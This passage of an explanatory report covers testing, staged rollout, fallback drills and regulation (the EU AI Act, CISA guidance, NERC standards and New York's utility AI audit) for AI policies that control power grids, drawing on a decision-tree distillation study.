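Engineers can also train a neural network and then replace it with a simpler model. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network on a 14-substation grid, recorded its choices whenever a line exceeded 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and this one had 100 possible endings, few enough for an engineer to read them all.

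They then ran each controller through 100 unseen three-week scenarios. The tree finished 59 of them, the network 37, and a controller that did nothing 3. A more complex controller, made of 100 larger trees with about 190,000 questions and endings in total, also finished 59.

Surprisingly, the tree beat the network it was copied from. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was not fully trained and still chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same situation. A better-trained network might have beaten the tree.

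An engineer reading the tree can see that it first checks which busbar a certain element is connected to, and that one leaf, which rearranges a single substation, covers 89.6% of the recorded cases. An operator can then ask whether that substation's equipment could withstand such frequent use, or what the tree would do while the substation is under repair. Most of the important checks concern the grid's layout and few concern line loads, so the tree may choose badly when a familiar layout carries unfamiliar loads.

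The tree and the network chose the same action in 78.3% of test states, and the network relied mainly on line loads. An audit of the tree therefore does not cover the network, so a company that approves the tree has to put the tree itself in control.

A policy that an auditor can read isn't necessarily safe either. The test contained up to 300 simulated weeks, the same number as in the calculation above. The tree ran for about 235 of them and collapsed 41 times, or about once every six weeks. In one scenario that it completed, it briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe it as a candidate for further work, not a safety-certified system.

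### From limited to wider control

Limited control is the first stage at which a policy's decisions affect the conditions it later faces. A company might limit the policy to one district, one season or a narrow range of settings, and alternate it with the old method, as in the cooling trials. Such a trial can't show how a city would respond if every charger and battery followed the same policy, so each expansion is a new test and should have its own stopping conditions.

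CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It also calls for preset thresholds at which control returns to conventional software or manual operation, and for logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

The fallback needs as much testing as the policy. Suppose a policy hands control to the fallback once a month, and the fallback fails in 1 of every 100 handovers. The grid then has a serious failure about every eight years, even if the policy behaves well the rest of the time. Showing that the fallback is that reliable takes about 300 drills without a failure, by the same arithmetic as before.

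Drills for switching back to the old rules should start from the conditions the policy leaves behind. A policy that rearranges the grid every five minutes may safely run lines at 95% of their limits, but the old rules, designed for lines at 70%, may not cope if they take over then. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the policy to stay within conditions from which the old rules can recover, though this gives up some of the savings.

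A company should record results by district, the reasons for overrides, and how often live data fall outside the range of the training data, because monitoring can reveal problems only in what is measured.

### Who must do what

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, which develops the system, must manage its risks, test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and design it to keep logs and to let people override or stop it. The deployer, such as a grid company, must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that builds its own policy has both sets of duties. The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

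These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, including energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems in service before the deadline are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

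It is also uncertain which grid policies the Act covers. A program that prevents overloads seems to be a safety component, but one that only lowers the cost of congestion may not be, even if both switch the same lines. Stock control is outside this category. Ride dispatch could come under the separate employment heading if it allocates work according to drivers' behaviour. The Act does not set an acceptable failure rate. The provider chooses the thresholds, so a test with 300 failure-free weeks could satisfy one company and not another.

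Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and then release it with preset limits on, for example, the number and value of its orders. Each year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. They also need a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds. A 2024 revision of the EU's wholesale energy rules extended duties on risk controls and notification to companies that trade power and gas by algorithm.

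These tests are designed to catch runaway orders and disorderly markets. Firms must also watch for manipulation such as spoofing, but two sellers that have learned to keep prices high would pass every capacity test. The rules do not cover retail pricing software, such as the software petrol stations use.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes North America's binding grid-reliability standards, requires grid companies to staff their control rooms with certified operators and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. These standards are not specific to AI, and the company remains responsible for meeting them whatever software it uses. CISA's document gives more detail on AI but creates no obligations. It advises companies to make suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let operators switch it off, and it says that large language models "almost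 certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

New York has started by auditing how its electric, gas and water utilities use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state launched the audit on 17 September 2026. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies on AI use. The Public Service Commission will compare those policies with accepted governance frameworks. Its concerns include cyberattacks, opaque decisions and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use.

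The uses reported so far are mostly forecasting, inspection and customer service, and none appears to involve a learned policy that switches lines. A regulator needs an inventory of these uses to notice when a tool moves from advice to control, although the inventory doesn't test the tools. A twice-yearly report could miss a change made between reports, so New York would learn more if it also required notice before each increase in a tool's authority.

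### Does heavy testing delay useful tools?

Some people in the industry worry more about delay than about haste. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, describes a meeting at PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, and concludes that "caution cannot be paralysis". This concern is reasonable. No policy could meet a requirement of thirty years of failure-free operation before being given authority, and it would be obsolete long before the thirty years ended. Existing practice also fails. If operators with conventional tools have a serious failure every five years, requiring proof that a policy would have only one every ten years could keep a better system out of use. Delay also costs money, since Britain's NESO estimated that better switching could save £75 million a year.

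If a major blackout costs £2 billion, an extra 3.75% chance of one each year cancels a £75 million annual saving. After 300 weeks of testing without a blackout, the test record alone can't rule out a chance ten times that large. A company that gives a policy full control at that point is relying on other evidence, such as engineering analysis and the strength of its fallback, and should be able to produce that evidence.

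Most of the benefit is also available before a policy has full control. The savings NESO describes come from better switching plans, which people can approve the day before. PJM similarly wants better tools for planning outages, forecasting and training operators, but Khan, its chief strategy officer, writes, "We’re not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

When a policy does need to act by itself, a company can shorten the testing by limiting the damage a failure could do. If the worst outcome is a warm office or an hour of inefficient switching in nine substations, a few months of alternating trials may be enough. The 1,560 weeks apply to failures that would be unacceptable even once in ten years. For those, a company should first ask whether the policy needs the power to cause them.
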